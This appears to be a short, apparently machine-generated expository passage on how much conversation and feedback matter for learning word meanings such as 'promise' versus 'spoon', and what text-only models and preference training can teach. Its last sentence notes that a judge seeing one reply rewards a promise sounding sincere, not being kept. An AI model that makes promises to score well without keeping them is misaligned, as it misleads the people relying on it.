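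How much conversation and feedback matter depends on the word. Part of learning what "promise" means is finding out what people expect of you after you make one, whereas you can use "spoon" correctly with someone you will never meet again. A text-only model can learn a lot about those expectations from novels, since many describe broken promises. Preference training could add the experience of being held to a promise, but a judge who sees only a single reply can assess whether the promise sounds sincere, not whether the model keeps it.
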